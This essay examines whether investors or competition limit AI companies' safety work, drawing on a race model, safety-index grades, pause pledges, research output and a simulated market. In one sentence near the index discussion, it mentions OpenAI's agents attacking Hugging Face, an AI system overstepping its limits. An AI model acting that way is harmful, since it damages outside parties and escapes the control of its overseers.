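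Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to a losing team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an e of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, both know this, and e is 1. If the weaker team takes no precautions, it scores 0.5. To stay ahead, the stronger team must limit its safety level to about 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.4, it could raise its safety level to about 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall to 60%.

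The stronger team can choose a higher safety level if losing matters less to the weaker one. Suppose e is 0.5, the lead is still 0.1, and the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.2. The weaker team could win only by cutting its level below 0.1, and winning would then be worth less than 0.1. If it lets the stronger team win, it gets half the value of a 20% chance of success, which is 0.1. It therefore has no reason to undercut the stronger team. In general, the stronger team's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

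Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities are random. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
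| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Having more teams, or more enmity between them, raises the risk here. Surprisingly, so does knowing how capable competitors are. A team that knows a competitor is close behind has a definite reason to cut its precautions, but without that knowledge it can't tell whether a cut would change the result. AI developers are closer to having this knowledge than to lacking it, because public tests rank their models every few weeks.

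The risk also depends on how much a team gains by skipping precautions. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, skipping them would add relatively little to a team's score. For two teams with an e of 1 that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 30%.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single winner and a single choice of safety level, whereas real companies compete for years and can recover from a late release. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, although some make products more reliable and easier to sell. The model is still useful because it shows that, even without pressure from investors, teams that all want to avoid a disaster can make one likely.

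### Where funding enters the model

Money affects a team's lead because it buys computing power and staff. An investor who raised the stronger team's capability from 0.6 to 0.9 would let it choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.1. Anthropic's founders have argued similarly that the company must lead in technology to lead on safety. But if investors give the competitor just as much, both capabilities rise and the lead stays at 0.1. A leader may also use its advantage to build a more capable model instead of a safer one.

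Ownership affects how much a team minds losing to a competitor (e). A venture fund that owns shares in only one AI developer loses its stake whether a competitor wins or the company destroys itself, so in purely financial terms its e is 1. A fund with equal stakes in both teams would have an e of 0. In practice, cross-ownership is usually too small to matter much. Google held 13.4% of Anthropic after the listing. If Google cared only about its share of the winner's value, its e towards Anthropic would be about 0.87, and if Anthropic had a lead of 0.1, it could maintain a safety level of 0.115 instead of 0.1.

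People without shares can also care a great deal about losing to a competitor. OpenAI's founders started a charity partly because they feared that Google would control powerful AI. Someone who thinks a competitor would misuse the technology may mind losing more than any shareholder would. Grants lower the financial part of e, but not the part that comes from fear of what a competitor would do.

An AI developer's financial commitments affect whether it can afford to stop competing. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A small nonprofit could keep such a promise fairly cheaply, but a company with hundreds of billions of dollars of computing contracts would probably go bankrupt if it did.

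Investors also affect how many teams there are. Venture capital funded the launch of xAI, SSI and many of the other new laboratories. In the model, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83% when e is 1 and every team knows every team's capability. Investors may therefore be partly responsible for competitive pressure even if they never ask a company to cut its safety work.

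### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has had no venture investors since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Google can fund the lab from the profits of its other businesses, and no venture fund has to sell shares in it by a certain date. If venture capital were the main obstacle to safety work, Google DeepMind should do noticeably better on safety than OpenAI and Anthropic.

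When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. They then spent years negotiating for separate legal status and a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. DeepMind had lost £477m in 2019 and could hardly have continued on the same scale without Google's money. A parent company can therefore have the kind of leverage that Weiss attributes to investors.

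Google's behaviour changed when its competition changed, although its owners stayed the same. It had kept its conversational AI, LaMDA, from general release, but less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google opened a chatbot called Bard to the public. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

This is some of the best evidence that competition can hurry a company with no venture investors. But Google may also have revised its view of the risks, because ChatGPT showed that people wanted chatbots and would forgive their mistakes. Investment also added to the pressure on Google, since Microsoft's money had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

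Google also has shareholders. When its chatbot Bard made a factual error in a promotional video in February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100bn in market value in a day. Google's founders hold most of the votes, so other shareholders could not have replaced the managers, but employees with shares would have noticed the fall.

Google DeepMind's recent safety record is mixed. Seven outside experts graded nine AI developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and ranked Google DeepMind third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. They credited it with strong watermarks, which help people recognise AI-generated material. It has also extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue unintended goals, and risks from using models inside the company. A Google DeepMind fund gives outside safety researchers $5m to $15m a year.

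The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release if its executives wanted to go ahead, and they found no formal audit. They also reported complaints of retaliation, staff dissent over military contracts, and a gap between what DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says about AI risk and how Google lobbies. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing any safety report on it, and described the early version as experimental.

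### Safety grades grouped by ownership

The index averages grades in six areas, with 4.0 for an A and 2.0 for a C. The December 2025 scores come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The last column counts published technical papers relevant to extreme risks from AI, from 2023 to May 2026:

| Ownership | Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Safety papers |
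|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC with a mission guardian | Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | 46 |
| PBC with a mission guardian | OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | 28 |
| Part of a large listed company | Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | 40 |
| Large listed company | Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 9 |
| Part of a large listed company | Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | 4 |
| Part of SpaceX | xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Started with venture funding | Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0 |
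| Started with venture funding | Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | 0 |
| Started with a hedge fund's money | DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | 0 |

The two highest-scoring companies have raised very large sums from investors, so taking investors' money does not by itself lead to a low score. Mistral, a French company that also grew on venture capital, scored lowest. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud are all backed by profitable businesses, but their scores range from 2.01 to 0.87.

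The scores correlate more closely with having a mission guardian than with the source of money. The two companies with guardians took the top two of nine places, which would happen once in 36 times if the ranking were random, or once in ten among only the five developers with US owners. But founders who already cared about safety were more likely to set up a guardian, so the guardians may have contributed little to the result.

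One of the index's six areas also gives credit for company structure, which accounts for part of the match. Without that area, the letter grades average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic still leads, but the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind almost disappears.

The index has other limits. Reviewers relied mainly on public information and company statements that nobody could check, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of the index's measures is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Because the July edition added measures of safety incidents and military use, small changes from December mean little.

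### Promises to pause

The strongest evidence that competitors, rather than investors, limit safety work is that companies with very different owners retreated from the same promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. Google DeepMind and Meta have no venture fund to satisfy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the retreat as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments had put anything durable in its place.

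Some of the new conditions refer directly to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option to slow down or pause, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. But the institute notes that each set the condition that several developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together under terms they could verify. None offered to pause first or defined what would start or end the pause.

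This is roughly how the teams in the race model would behave, since a leader would lose its lead by stopping alone but keep it if every team stopped together. But a company that wanted to continue for the sake of its share price would also have good reason to blame competitors, because that sounds better than blaming shareholders. The wording of a company's promise is therefore weak evidence of its motive.

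The companies' positions on regulation do not correspond to their ownership either. The reviewers considered Anthropic generally supportive of AI safety laws, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile. A company that wants to be careful but fears being overtaken should welcome a law that binds all its competitors. Google's opposition is therefore evidence against the view that competition alone limits its safety work, although a US law would not bind Chinese developers, and Google may think particular laws are badly written.

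### What companies publish and whom they employ

University researchers have no investors and no product to launch, so their work offers a comparison with that of AI firms. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading US universities. With help from an AI model, they identified 1,178 of these papers as work on safety or reliability.

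About one in six company papers was on safety, compared with about one in eight university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety papers than any of the universities did. On these measures, commercial owners have not crowded out published safety research.

Companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and did less research on what happens once people use them. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, false statements, and medical or financial advice. Strauss and colleagues argue that a company has reason not to publicise problems that could hurt sales or attract lawsuits.

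But the figure for universities was only 6%. If commercial incentives were the whole explanation, one would expect a much larger difference. Strauss and colleagues offer another explanation, that academics cannot get the records of real conversations they would need. The companies hold those records, so commercial secrecy may limit university research as well.

The study combines the five companies, so it cannot show whether a venture-funded company neglects these subjects more than Google or Microsoft does. It also counts only what companies publish, and a company may continue research that it no longer publishes.

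Figures for staff and computing would be more useful, but companies rarely give them. The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size. No comparable figures exist for computing power, although the dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team centred on a shortage of chips.

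Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether common tricks can get around the refusals. Every company's models take the same test, which avoids some of the problems of grading documents. But most customers want models that pass it, so a company could score well and still neglect research that no customer will pay for.

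### A simulated market with four kinds of funder

Researchers can change the funders in a simulation, which they cannot do with real companies. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market with six AI developers, a testing organisation, a regulator, the news media and 51 groups of customers. Venture capital firms, corporations, governments and foundations supply money. Language models can play the developers, funders and regulator, while fixed rules determine the customers' behaviour.

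In each simulated month, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and products. Safety spending makes incidents less likely. The testing organisation then publishes scores, and the funders decide where to put their money after seeing the scores, sales, news coverage and incidents. A developer that scores well attracts more money, which it can use to raise its scores further.

The tests in this market give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers need, and late in a run they give less weight to safety than customers need. Developers that chase high scores can therefore neglect safety even when customers want it. Any of the four kinds of funder could strengthen this pattern by relying on the same scores. Investors and competition could then reinforce each other, since funders reward the companies that are winning and companies compete partly for funding.

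In an experiment, Dave and colleagues changed how much of each test the developers could see in advance. Keeping test questions and their weights secret brought most scores closer to customers' actual satisfaction, but made a few less accurate. The researchers did not test whether one kind of funder was better for safety.

A later experiment could give the same total budget to foundations in one run and to venture funds in another, then compare the developers' safety spending. The result would depend heavily on how the researchers had told each funder to behave. Venture funds programmed to pursue only growth, for example, would probably lead to less safety work. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses. Testing those hypotheses would require evidence about real funders.

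### How to separate the two causes

Nine companies would be too few to show how ownership affects safety work even if they differed only in ownership, and they differ in many other ways. The lowest-scoring companies include Chinese and French ones, which operate under different laws, and some of the highest-scoring have founders who have worried about AI risk for years. All nine also compete in the same market, so none shows what its owners would do without competitors.

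Competition and investment also cause each other, because investors fund new competitors and a competitor's success makes a company seek more investment. If a company halves its testing time just after a funding round, its investors may have demanded the cut, or a competitor's new model may have prompted both the funding round and the cut.

A better comparison would use events that affect competition but not ownership, such as an unexpected release by another developer. Researchers could compare how long companies with different owners tested their next models. The numbers here are invented:

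| | Usual testing time | Testing time after a surprise release |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories with a profitable parent | 30 days | 20 days |
| Laboratories that depend on venture funding | 30 days | 12 days |

The ten-day fall in both groups would suggest that competition matters whoever owns the company. The further eight-day fall in the second group would suggest that depending on investors makes a company react more strongly. Researchers would need many releases to rule out chance, and would have to check that the companies in the second group were not also smaller or further behind.

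Other events, such as a fund's approaching deadline, change investors' needs but not competition. Following Barrot's work on these deadlines, researchers could take several hundred AI startups and compare those whose main investor must soon close its fund with similar startups whose investor has eight years left. If the first group moved more staff from safety research to products, and competitors' releases could not explain the difference, the deadline would be a likely cause. This test would suit small companies better than Anthropic or OpenAI, which have too many investors for one fund's deadline to matter much.

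The most direct evidence would be internal records. Board papers could show whether an investor or a competitor came up when managers shortened a test. Monthly figures for safety staff and computing power, compared with the dates of funding rounds and competitors' releases, would show which of these events usually came before a change in safety resources. Companies may not want to publish these figures, because how they divide their computing power can reveal their plans. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish totals for each type of owner, but some groups have only two or three large developers, so competitors might still work out a single company's figures.
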